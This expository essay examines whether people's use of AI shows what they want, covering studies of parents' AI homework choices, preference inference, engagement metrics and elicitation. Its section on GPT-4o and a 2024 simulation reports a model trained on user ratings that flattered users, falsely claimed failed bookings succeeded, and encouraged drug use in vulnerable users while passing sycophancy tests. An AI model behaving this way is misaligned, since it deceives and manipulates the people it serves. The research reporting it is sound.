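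The ChatGPT result may even suggest that behaviour is a better guide to what people want than their stated preference. People chose the professional before they had seen what either adviser would recommend, and those who saw ChatGPT's recommendations were more satisfied. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* attributes the initial choice to uncertainty about what AI can do. If so, the preference for a human was less informed, and participants might have dropped it after a few rounds. However, satisfaction does not prove that the advice was good, as the experiments on flattery show.

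People can also like AI advice without being influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Those who received advice preferred the AI's to the human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give. A high rating for the conversation with ChatGPT would therefore have been a poor guide to its influence, as low trust was in the experiment with imaginary disputes.

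These mismatches don't show whether people minded being influenced. An investor who discovered that a chatbot had influenced her investments might feel manipulated or well advised. To find out, researchers would have to show people how much the advice had changed their decisions and then ask what they thought of that, much as the oracle study did with its charts.

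## Wanting AI for oneself and wanting it for everyone

When people looked at charts of their own chatbot use, they were judging their own habits and treating everyone else's as fixed. Ruth does the same when she tells her sister she would rather write her own messages. Her friends have assistants too and may now expect quick replies. If none of them had one, she might want something different.

A person's conditional preference is what she wants given what other people are doing, while her collective preference is what she wants everyone to do. Usage figures can reflect only conditional preferences, because Ruth can choose whether to send a draft but not whether messaging apps should have assistants. When the two preferences conflict, people may be in a collective trap, where they adopt a product because others have, even though many would prefer that nobody had it.

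### How everyone can adopt what they would vote against

Suppose Ruth's sister has a teenage son who could use AI for his homework. She thinks it would raise his marks now but leave him worse at thinking for himself, a loss of 2. Marks matter mainly by comparison, so being ahead of his classmates is worth 3, being behind costs 3, and being level is worth nothing. How well he does depends on what his classmates do:

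| | Classmates do not use AI | Classmates use AI |
|---|---|---|
| He does not use AI | 0 | −3 |
| He uses AI | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

He is better off using AI whatever his classmates do. The same table applies to every other family, so every child uses AI and ends up with −2. Yet if the parents could vote, they would all choose a class without AI, where every child gets 0. A company that only counted users would see that the whole class had adopted its product, but not that every parent would vote against it.

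This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. That outcome is easier to avoid if being ahead is worth only 1. A boy who uses AI alone then gets −1, so he has no reason to start when nobody else does, and the parents could keep an agreement to refuse AI as long as they trusted one another. In the original table, each parent would be tempted to break it. In both versions, a parent who refuses AI on her own leaves her son with −3.

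### What parents would pay

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues tested whether real parents are in this position. *PNAS* published the paper in 2026 as *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*. The two main experiments involved 1,992 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

Parents stated the most they would pay for their child to have a three-month premium subscription to Claude, worth $60. For one parent in a hundred, the researchers then drew a random sum of money. If the parent had stated more than this sum, she got the subscription. Otherwise, she got the money. These rules give parents a reason to answer truthfully, because a parent who values the subscription at $25 but states $10 may get $15 when she would rather have had the subscription.

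Each parent made four bids, for cases in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in her state used AI. The researchers promised to use the bid for whichever case was closest to the truth. On average, bids rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in adoption. Between 20% and 80% adoption, they rose by more than 60%, or about $11 according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), an announcement from a research cluster involved in the study.

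Rising bids alone don't show a trap. A telephone is worth more when other people have one, but telephone owners don't wish that telephones had never existed. So the researchers also asked parents whether they would prefer that "no student was allowed to use AI tools" and students learned as before.

In the first experiment, all the parents read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they are using it. About half also read a warning about a field experiment in which students who had used AI later scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning without it. Parents who read the warning came to expect that AI would harm students' thinking, while the others still expected a benefit. Among the warned parents, 57% preferred that no student use AI, compared with 44% of the others. But the warned parents bid only 36 cents less, against an average bid of about $23, a difference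 that could easily be due to chance.

The payoff table explains part of this. If the learning loss rises from 2 to 2.5, a ban becomes more attractive, and the son is still better off using AI when his classmates do. But his advantage from using it falls from 1 to 0.5, so his mother should bid less. Another effect in the researchers' formal model could offset this fall. If skills are worth more among other skilled people, her son's skills matter less when his classmates are losing theirs.

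In the second experiment, neither group read about short-term benefits, and the warning lowered bids by $4.22, about as much as a 24-point fall in peer adoption would have. The published abstract's claim that risk information "has little effect on individual demand" fits the first experiment better than the second. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that parents worry less about their child falling behind when they haven't been told about the short-term benefits. Outside an experiment, though, most parents probably hear about both the benefits and the risks.

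In the first experiment, 458 of the 993 parents would have preferred that no student use AI, yet they let their own child use it. This is the most direct evidence of a conflict. When asked why, about 20% gave answers about social pressure, such as "I don't want them to fall behind their peers". This was the most common kind of answer, and the researchers think the figure understates how many parents felt that way. But other parents said they allowed AI only outside schoolwork or under supervision, which is compatible with wanting it out of schools. Others said they couldn't control what their child did, which describes the child's choice rather than the parent's.

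The sample was also selective, because the researchers kept only the 49.9% of parents who correctly answered a question about the bidding rules. The parents entered all four bids on one screen, which may have encouraged some to give a different number for each.

### Pressure or information

Parents might also bid more for a popular product because they take its popularity as a sign of quality, as diners do when they pick a busy restaurant. Economists call this social learning. Parents who bid more for this reason wouldn't be trapped, and they should think better of AI, and be less keen to ban it, when more teenagers use it.

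Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in two more experiments. They asked 200 parents to imagine that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI, and support for a ban was nearly the same in both groups. With so few parents, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten points. They then told 674 American parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI, using answers from their earlier surveys so that both statements were true. Again they found no significant difference in support for a ban, and none in how parents rated Claude's quality or the importance of knowing how to use AI.

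These results make social learning less likely as the main explanation, but they don't exclude it. The information in the larger experiment changed parents' estimates of teenage AI use by only 15 points. At $1.83 per ten points, that would have changed their bids by less than $3. A small improvement in perceived quality could explain a change of that size, and the experiment might not have been able to detect it.

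In the smaller experiment, most parents also said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if no classmates did. If they meant it, their preferences match the version of the table where an agreement would hold. But parents in the first main experiment still bid about $17 on average when only 20% of teenagers used AI. So peer pressure increased a demand that was already there, and some parents presumably think a good chatbot is useful for homework.

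### The precedent of TikTok

The idea that people can be trapped by a product they use every day comes from earlier research on social media. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on TikTok. On average, users would pay $55 for four weeks of access, or $39 if fewer students on their campus had it. But the same users would pay an average of $24 to have it turned off for everyone on campus. Users who would prefer that a platform didn't exist most often said they used it for fear of missing out.

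An economist who asked only about individual access would have counted TikTok as a benefit of $55 per user. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate of what AI is worth to Americans also covers only individual access, so it doesn't measure how much people would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone to go without AI. AI might still have a positive value by that measure, because many uses of a chatbot, such as working out why the boiler is making a noise, have little to do with keeping up with other people.

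Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues point out that a company in such a market can increase demand by making things worse for non-users, without improving the product. Ruth's messaging app could do this by showing her friends how long she usually takes to reply. More people would then use the drafts, and the usage figures would look the same as if the drafts had improved.

### Individually sensible, collectively worse

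In the homework case, children harm one another because marks are relative. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes a different route to a similar result. In its mathematical model, people work in pairs, like students on a joint assignment, and share the benefit equally. Each person can do her part herself, have an AI do it or do nothing.

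The model assumes that using AI costs less than doing the work, and that people copy whoever is doing better. It also assumes that AI work is as good as human work when hardly anyone uses AI, but gets worse as use spreads. The reason is model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety that can occur when developers train new models on the output of older ones.

In one of the paper's examples, doing the work costs 2 and using AI costs 1.5. When both partners do the work themselves, each gets a benefit of 4.5, or 2.5 after the cost. The first people to switch to AI save 0.5 and lose almost nothing in quality, so others copy them, and the AI's work gets worse. The switching stops when half the population uses AI. By then, a person who uses it loses 0.5 in quality, which cancels her saving, and her partner loses another 0.5. Everyone ends up with 2.25 on average, down from 2.5 before AI existed.

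People who still do their own work put in as much effort as before, but half their partners now bring something worse, so they are worse off than they were without AI. The AI users must be doing equally badly, since otherwise people would still be switching. Baumann and colleagues prove that everyone ends up worse off whenever people would have done the task without AI and quality falls steeply enough that some of them still do it themselves.

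In other cases, AI makes people better off by helping with tasks that nobody would otherwise bother to do, such as transcribing a routine meeting. If quality falls only slowly, everyone switches to AI, and they gain as long as the effort saved is worth more than the quality lost. With a slower decline in the same example, everyone ends up with 2.6. But people can get into the habit of using AI where it helps and then use it where it does harm. Ruth might get used to sending AI drafts to her dentist and then send them to her friends.

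The paper's title states as fact a conclusion that follows only under these assumptions. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the decline in quality is hard to measure. AI models have so far improved as their use has spread, so any decline has been smaller than the gains from other sources. The argument also holds only if AI work is no better than human work. If AI users brought better work to the partnership, the people who still did their own work would benefit.

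### Rising use and low expectations

Surveys in 2026 show use of AI rising while many people expect it to be bad for society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. In it, 49% said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although the question had changed slightly. But 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. Respondents were less gloomy about its effect on their own lives (31% negative, 23% positive), and 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% said chatbots hurt it.

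The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, found a similar rise in the six countries it has followed since 2024. Weekly use of AI went from 18% to 34% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), and then to 51%, according to Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026). When asked why they use AI, 64% chose the convenience of a faster and easier answer, and only 21% said it was more reliable than other sources. People were optimistic about its use by scientists and in healthcare but pessimistic about its use by politicians, governments and the news media, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), an online summary of the full results.

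People can use AI and expect it to harm society without contradicting themselves. A commuter can drive to work because there is no good bus and still think cars have made her city worse. If she stopped driving, she would arrive late and the traffic would be the same. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form isn't predicting what AI will do to jobs.

The users and the pessimists are unlikely to be entirely different people. Pew's 49% and 40% add up to less than 100%, so in principle every pessimist could be a non-user, but adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI and are also the most negative about it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a poll that shows an overlap for one worry. In it, 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week and 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people, so at least 34% must have been in both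 groups.

Even those people may not be in a trap. A person is trapped only if they use AI partly because others do and would prefer that nobody used it. The surveys didn't measure either condition. Someone who expects AI to weaken human bonds may still think its medical benefits are worth the loss. The 63% of Americans who told Pew that AI is advancing too quickly might want it to slow down rather than disappear. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a survey of nine countries which found that people use AI, see its benefits and want rules rather than bans.

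Pessimism about AI isn't universal either. Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views in all of them, though the wording affected the size of the gap. But Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. If rising use and public pessimism together proved that people were trapped, Americans would be trapped but people in most of the other countries would not, even where they used AI for the same reasons.

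### Is a wish for a ban sincere?

A sceptic could doubt that parents really want a ban, since they gave up nothing by saying that no student should use AI, and some may have said so because it sounded responsible. Their bids involved real money, so on this view the bids are better evidence. The warning did raise support for a ban by 13 points, which suggests that parents were responding to reasons. But a parent who has just read about falling test scores may also guess which answer the researchers expect. The TikTok study is stronger here because students had to say how much a shutdown was worth to them, which is harder to answer by just saying what sounds responsible.

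One might also suspect that people who want a ban mainly want to restrict others. In the payoff table, the best result for Ruth's sister is 1, which her son gets if he alone uses AI. The researchers asked about all students, so their question didn't offer her that result. But she might support a ban because she expects other families to obey it while her son keeps using AI at home. Non-users can also support a ban without giving anything up. When Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues included students who didn't use TikTok, the average payment to turn it off rose from $24 to $43. The $24 figure is better evidence of a trap because it comes from people who would lose something they use.

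Even if most parents sincerely want a ban, they would be deciding for the rest. Among parents who had read the warning, 43% still didn't say they wanted AI kept from all students, and some of their children may have nobody else to help with homework. Answers to other questions sound quite different. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) describes a survey in which 57.6% of parents of middle and high school students wanted material on responsible AI use in all classes. This doesn't have to conflict with support for a ban. A mother might wish that AI had never reached her son's school and, now that it has, want him to learn to use it well.

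Researchers could test the collective preference more directly by asking parents to bid for a term without AI for their child's whole year group, and then running such a term in a few schools. Parents who wanted to keep AI could make negative bids to show how much it was worth to them. Parents might bid differently after a public deliberation where they heard from families who would be worse off without AI. The schools would also have to check that students followed the ban at home, since a parent who expected her own child to break it would be bidding for an advantage over the other students.

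## Learning human values from observed behaviour

Few companies will run an experiment in schools to find out whether people want their product, but they already have records of how people use it. AI researchers have developed methods for inferring what people want from such records, the best known of which is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each outcome a score, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. An assistant that knew a person's reward function could serve them in situations where nobody has seen them choose.

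People make mistakes, so the method needs some account of how choices relate to rewards. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, which means they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In the usual formula, the chance that someone picks an option is proportional to

e^(k × the option's reward)

where e is about 2.718 and k, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably she picks what is better for her. At k = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost never makes a mistake. With two options, only the difference between their rewards matters:

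chance of picking A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (reward of A − reward of B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model from the email study in another form, and developers commonly use it to train reward models on pairwise comparisons.

Suppose 73% of users accept an AI's draft when they could write their own message, and k is 1. The formula gives 73% when the difference in reward is 1, so a learner (the program doing the inferring) that ignores effort will rate the draft 1 higher than the user's own message. A second learner subtracts 2 from the reward of writing a message to account for the effort. The difference must still be 1 after this subtraction, so the second learner rates the draft 1 lower than the message itself.

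Both learners fit the data perfectly, so if another million users accepted drafts at the same rate, each learner would only become more confident in its own conclusion. The inference also depends on the assumed value of k. If k were one half, the first learner would infer that the draft was better by 2. If k were −1, people would tend to pick what was worse for them, and the same 73% would mean that the draft was worse by 1, even with no effort involved.

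### Separating wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They explain a person's behaviour using a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which represents everything that turns her wants into actions, including her reasoning, biases and lapses. A learner observes only the behaviour and has to infer both. Their theorem shows that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

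Some absurd explanations therefore fit Ruth's taps exactly. She might want nothing and send drafts mechanically. She might want precisely what she does, so that she has never made a mistake. Or she might want the opposite of everything she does and fail every time.

More observation can't rule these out, since the theorem already assumes the learner knows what she would do in every situation. A learner that acts on the wrong explanation could also do a lot of harm. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function fits everything it has observed and places that policy at least half as far below the best possible result as the worst possible policy.

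Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists do, would not help a learner rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and the absurd explanations are short by this measure. Once a program can reproduce Ruth's behaviour, it takes very little extra code to add that she wants whatever she does. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version, in which she wants the opposite and her planner works backwards. Reversing both parts takes one short instruction, so the two versions are about equally simple.

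Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, it would need to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They don't prove this part, and it has a gap. The sensible explanation could be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce Ruth's behaviour, if her brain really works by pursuing aims imperfectly. The absurd explanations would then be slightly more complex, because they would have to reproduce her behaviour first. But such a small difference is a weak reason to reject the reversed version.

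They think a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these, but people constantly make them about each other and often agree. If Ruth begins a message to her boss with "Hi Mum", people will assume she made a mistake.

Extra data can help a great deal, given some assumptions. Suppose the company makes sending a draft as much work as writing a message. Then 73% of users will still accept the draft if the learner that ignored effort was right, compared with only 27% if the other learner was right. To interpret the result, the company has to assume that the change affects only effort and that people still choose according to the formula.

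Even this experiment wouldn't show whether the effort ought to count. It belongs in Ruth's reward function if it is a real burden to her, and in her planner if she is only briefly reluctant.

The company could also ask Ruth. But her answer is behaviour too, so a learner would still need an assumption about when people mean what they say. It might reasonably assume, for instance, that her calm, informed opinion of her habit is better evidence of what she wants than the habit itself, but nobody could derive that assumption from her taps.

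### How good the model of error must be

Behaviour is still useful evidence of what people want. Psychologists know a lot about how people make mistakes, and a learner can start from that knowledge. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined how accurate the learner's model of the person has to be. They found that one can construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They supported this result with simulated and human data from control tasks.

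In the example of the drafts, a small error in the assumed effort causes only a small error in the estimate. With 73% acceptance and k = 1, the draft's inferred advantage is 1 minus the assumed effort. If the true effort is 2 and the learner assumes 1.5, its estimate is off by only 0.5, and it still concludes correctly that users value their own messages more. But when the draft and the user's own message are close in value, a small error can reverse the conclusion. If the true effort is 1.1, the draft is worse by 0.1, and a learner that assumes 0.9 will conclude that the draft is better.

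According to *Human irrationality* (2021), irrational behaviour can even make inference easier if the learner knows what kind of irrationality it is. The noisy-choice formula suggests one way this could happen. If someone always picks the better letter, her choices reveal only which one she prefers, but if she picks it 73% of the time and the learner knows k, they also reveal how strongly she prefers it.

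However, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality makes the inferences less accurate. In simulations, treating every mistake as random noise reduced accuracy far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A learner that treats her mistake as random noise concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

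Learners can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who effectively can't judge a cheaper package on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. AI companies could easily make the milder mistake, for example by recording that someone chose an AI summary over the search results when the results were off the screen.

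These findings are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because in each case the learner's model of human error comes from outside the behaviour it is interpreting. They are good evidence that a better model of human psychology can improve a learner's inferences. But in a simulated task, researchers can choose the person's goal and check whether the learner finds it, and nobody can check an inference about Ruth's friendships that way.

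### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how online platforms can harm users by misinterpreting their behaviour. It compares a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The paper assumes that platforms, like the host, mean well, so any harm in the model comes from this error rather than from pursuing profit.

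The user in the model goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. She has an impulsive self, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app in the first place. Three quantities describe the content:

- **Value** is the average benefit of an item to the reflective self while she still wants more.
- **Span** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
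- **Moreishness** is the chance that an item draws the impulsive self straight on to the next one, so that the user doesn't consider leaving.

Each item also takes time that she could have spent on something else, and we can count that time as worth 1. At first the reflective self wants to be there, and this phase lasts 1 ÷ (1 − span) items on average. After that she gains nothing, but the impulsive self may keep her going for a while. Over a whole session, the averages are:

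number of items = 1 ÷ (1 − span) + moreishness ÷ (1 − moreishness)

net value = (value − 1) ÷ (1 − span) − moreishness ÷ (1 − moreishness)

Suppose the value is 3, the span is 0.8 and nothing is moreish. The user sees 5 items on average and gains 2 from each, so her net value is 10. The company then changes its content, and the average session grows to 9 items. Several changes could have caused this increase.

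| What changed | Value | Span | Moreishness | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Content stays interesting for longer | 3 | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Content is better but harder to stop | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 10 |
| Content is padded out | 2 | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Content is only harder to stop | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |

A company that looked only at session length would count all four changes as the same success. Padded content can make people spend too long on a product even if they haven't lost self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. A chatbot that spread a simple answer over several replies would have the same effect.

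If the company increases moreishness alone, sessions keep getting longer. At a moreishness of 0.9, they average 14 items and the net value is 1. At about 0.91, they average 15 items and the net value is zero. Any further increase makes the reflective self stop opening the app, so engagement falls from 15 items to none. In this case, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user no better off than if she had never opened the app.

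Engagement is a good guide to what users want when nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the user then loses little if a company maximises engagement. Suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.05, every option has a value within 0.1 of 3, and the content that is best for the user would keep her for 10 items. That content has a net value of about 20, and she loses at most about 2.2 of it if the company maximises engagement instead. Many uses of AI probably meet the condition on moreishness. Someone who asks a chatbot to convert a recipe to metric units feels no urge to convert another.

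A company can also learn more by collecting other data. It could insert breaks, since people who still want more will carry on afterwards, while many who are merely hooked will leave. It could check whether fewer people open the app as sessions get longer, or ask people how long they had meant to stay. In both moreish cases in the table, people would have wanted 5 items on average but seen 9.

The model makes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because it treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. It also assumes that the user can predict how much she will get out of a visit, but on Sunday Ruth forgets how tired she will be on Tuesday. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how moreish any real product is.

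### Ratings in the training of GPT-4o

Explicit ratings, like session lengths, can mislead a company. They contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, although the company described them as one of several causes.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update changed how the company used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

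Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering reply outscore an honest one, even when users' opinions stay the same. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 5 on the main signal and 3 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 4 and 6. If ratings count one fifth as much as the main signal, the honest reply wins by 5.6 to 5.2. If they count half as much, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6.5.

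OpenAI had reason to use the ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people's rating errors aren't random. A larger sample would even out accidental button presses, but if many users rate agreement too highly, it will only reinforce the reward model's tendency to score agreement highly.

The checks before launch didn't make up for this. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions in response to the problem, and on Monday it began a full withdrawal. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and offer some new versions first to users who volunteered to give feedback. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests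 looked good, which means that expert judgement should sometimes outweigh what users appear to like.

Five months before the withdrawal, researchers had produced much worse behaviour in a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see this. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users rated it before finding out.

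In another setting, simulated users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them. It behaved properly with everyone else, so its average behaviour would have looked fine. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. When the researchers used other language models to filter out problematic conversations, the training sometimes produced subtler manipulation instead.

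The vulnerable users may have been easier to recognise than real ones, because the researchers gave them descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how common such behaviour is in the assistants people use. It suggests that a company should look at how its model treats small groups of users, as well as at the model's average behaviour.

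### Systems that change what they measure

All these methods try to measure existing preferences. But an assistant that someone uses every day may change her preferences, and then the company is measuring preferences that its own product helped create. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. In its framework, an AI's actions can change a person's outlook, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each outlook has its own reward function, so the same action can score well under one and badly under another.

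In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want to see more of them. The first such recommendation scores −100 because Bob judges it by his original outlook, and each later one scores +100 because he judges it by his new outlook. If the system maximises the total score and plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have an objective much like this one.

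Bob's later satisfaction is genuine, so a survey of satisfied users would include him. The intuition that his original preferences should count depends on what the recommendations are about. If they were for opera, the same numbers could describe a man who learns to love something he used to avoid. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of such a case may not determine which set of preferences should count. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns wants and errors at one time. Bob's case requires the same kind of judgement about wants at different times.

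Carroll and colleagues' analysis gives reasons both for and against OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Clickbait pleases people now and makes them distrust the system later, so a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. The same could be true of flattery, if people tire of it. But planning further ahead also gives the system more time to benefit from changing people. Converting Bob isn't worthwhile over one step but is over three. If Ruth would be easier to please once she stopped caring about writing her own messages, an assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction over several years would have an incentive to bring that about.

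Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each either leaves an incentive for unwanted influence or risks making the system too cautious to be useful. If an assistant serves only the preferences Ruth had at the start, it may hold her to them after she has had good reason to change her mind. If it serves the preferences she ends up with, it can succeed by changing her preferences so that she approves of whatever it did. Training on human comparisons resembles this second objective, since raters judge a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them.

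Their most cautious proposal allows a policy only if the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing under every outlook they could come to have. This would allow help that Ruth would welcome whatever she came to think about drafts, such as correcting a wrong address. But where her possible outlooks conflict, doing nothing may be the only policy it allows, as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it.

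Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence preferences and try to set limits on how. They describe preferences as having several layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. A system should try to improve a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints. In Ruth's case, these would mean roughly the following:

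- The assistant shouldn't increase the conflict between her wish to be finished and her idea of herself as a good friend.
- When she looks back, she should approve of how things have gone.
- The assistant shouldn't change her preferences too much or too quickly, compared with how they would otherwise have developed.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate, for example about whether her friends mind the drafts.
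- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open, which might include keeping her able to write without it.

The constraints can compensate for one another's weaknesses. An assistant that gradually persuaded Ruth to stop caring about her own messages might satisfy the second constraint, because she would approve when she looked back, but it could still violate the third by changing her too much. The proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to measure conflict between layers of preference, how much influence is too much, or what to use as the point of comparison.

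Researchers could at least measure the assistant's influence. A company could give the drafting assistant to a randomly chosen half of its users and, a year later, ask both halves how they would like to write to their friends. Any reliable difference would be an effect of the assistant. To decide whether the effect was acceptable, someone would still have to judge which changes are improvements. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that limiting influence isn't always the right aim, because a person may already be on a harmful path. An assistant may have good reason, for example, to try to change what a person with an addiction wants.

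## Methods for eliciting considered preferences

A company that wants its assistant to do what Ruth would endorse can ask her, but her answer may depend on when and how it asks. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person prefers or values. A thumbs-up button is a crude example, and researchers have tried several that take more care. A good one should pass five tests:

- The person knows the relevant facts when she answers. Ruth should know, for instance, whether her friends mind getting drafts.
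- She would give the same answer next week, unless she had a reason to change her mind.
- The procedure doesn't steer her, for example through the order of the questions or the interviewer's suggestions.
- Her answer predicts how she will feel later. If the app follows it, she should have fewer regrets than if the app had followed her taps.
- A company can afford to use the procedure with millions of people.

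The tests can conflict. Information takes time and money to provide, and whoever selects it can steer the answer. Stability alone is weak evidence that a preference is considered, since a stubborn person who knows nothing about the subject may never change their mind.

### How much answers vary anyway

Before crediting a method with changing someone's mind, we need to know how often people change their answers without it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so people wouldn't recognise them.

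The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions deviated from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

Suppose Ruth departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time. Two of her answers to the same question will differ whenever exactly one of them is unusual, which happens 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If researchers questioned people like her before and after an hour of reflection, about a third would appear to have changed their minds, even if the reflection did nothing. If they departed from their usual answers only 6% of the time, the figure would still be 11%.

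Some of the variation was probably more than noise. When Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, they found that some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have worked out what mattered to them or become tired. An AI should follow their later choices in the first case and perhaps their earlier ones in the second, but the choices look the same in both cases.

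The repeated questions could help a little, because people are less likely to have a real change of heart within one sitting than over several days. Differences within a session therefore give a rough estimate of the noise. If answers from different days differ more than that, something has changed, though not necessarily for the better. Keswani and colleagues think researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. If someone says she has decided that drinking shouldn't count against a patient, that is evidence of a change of mind that her choices alone could not provide. But people can invent reasons, as the participants in the email study may have done when they stressed urgency.

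AI models trained individually for each participant made wrong predictions about 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were unsteady in both their answers and their weights than for the 147 steadiest. Ruth may be steadier about her friends than these participants were about which strangers should get kidneys, because she has had more practice. The study covered at most two weeks, so it can't show how much people's views change over years.

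### Rating advice after seeing the result

If Ruth rates a draft before her friend has read it, her rating includes a guess about how the friend will take it. The assistant can influence that guess, for example by telling her that the draft is warm and sure to help. An assistant trained on such ratings can score well by making her too hopeful. A hindsight rating avoids some of this because Ruth gives it after she knows the consequences.

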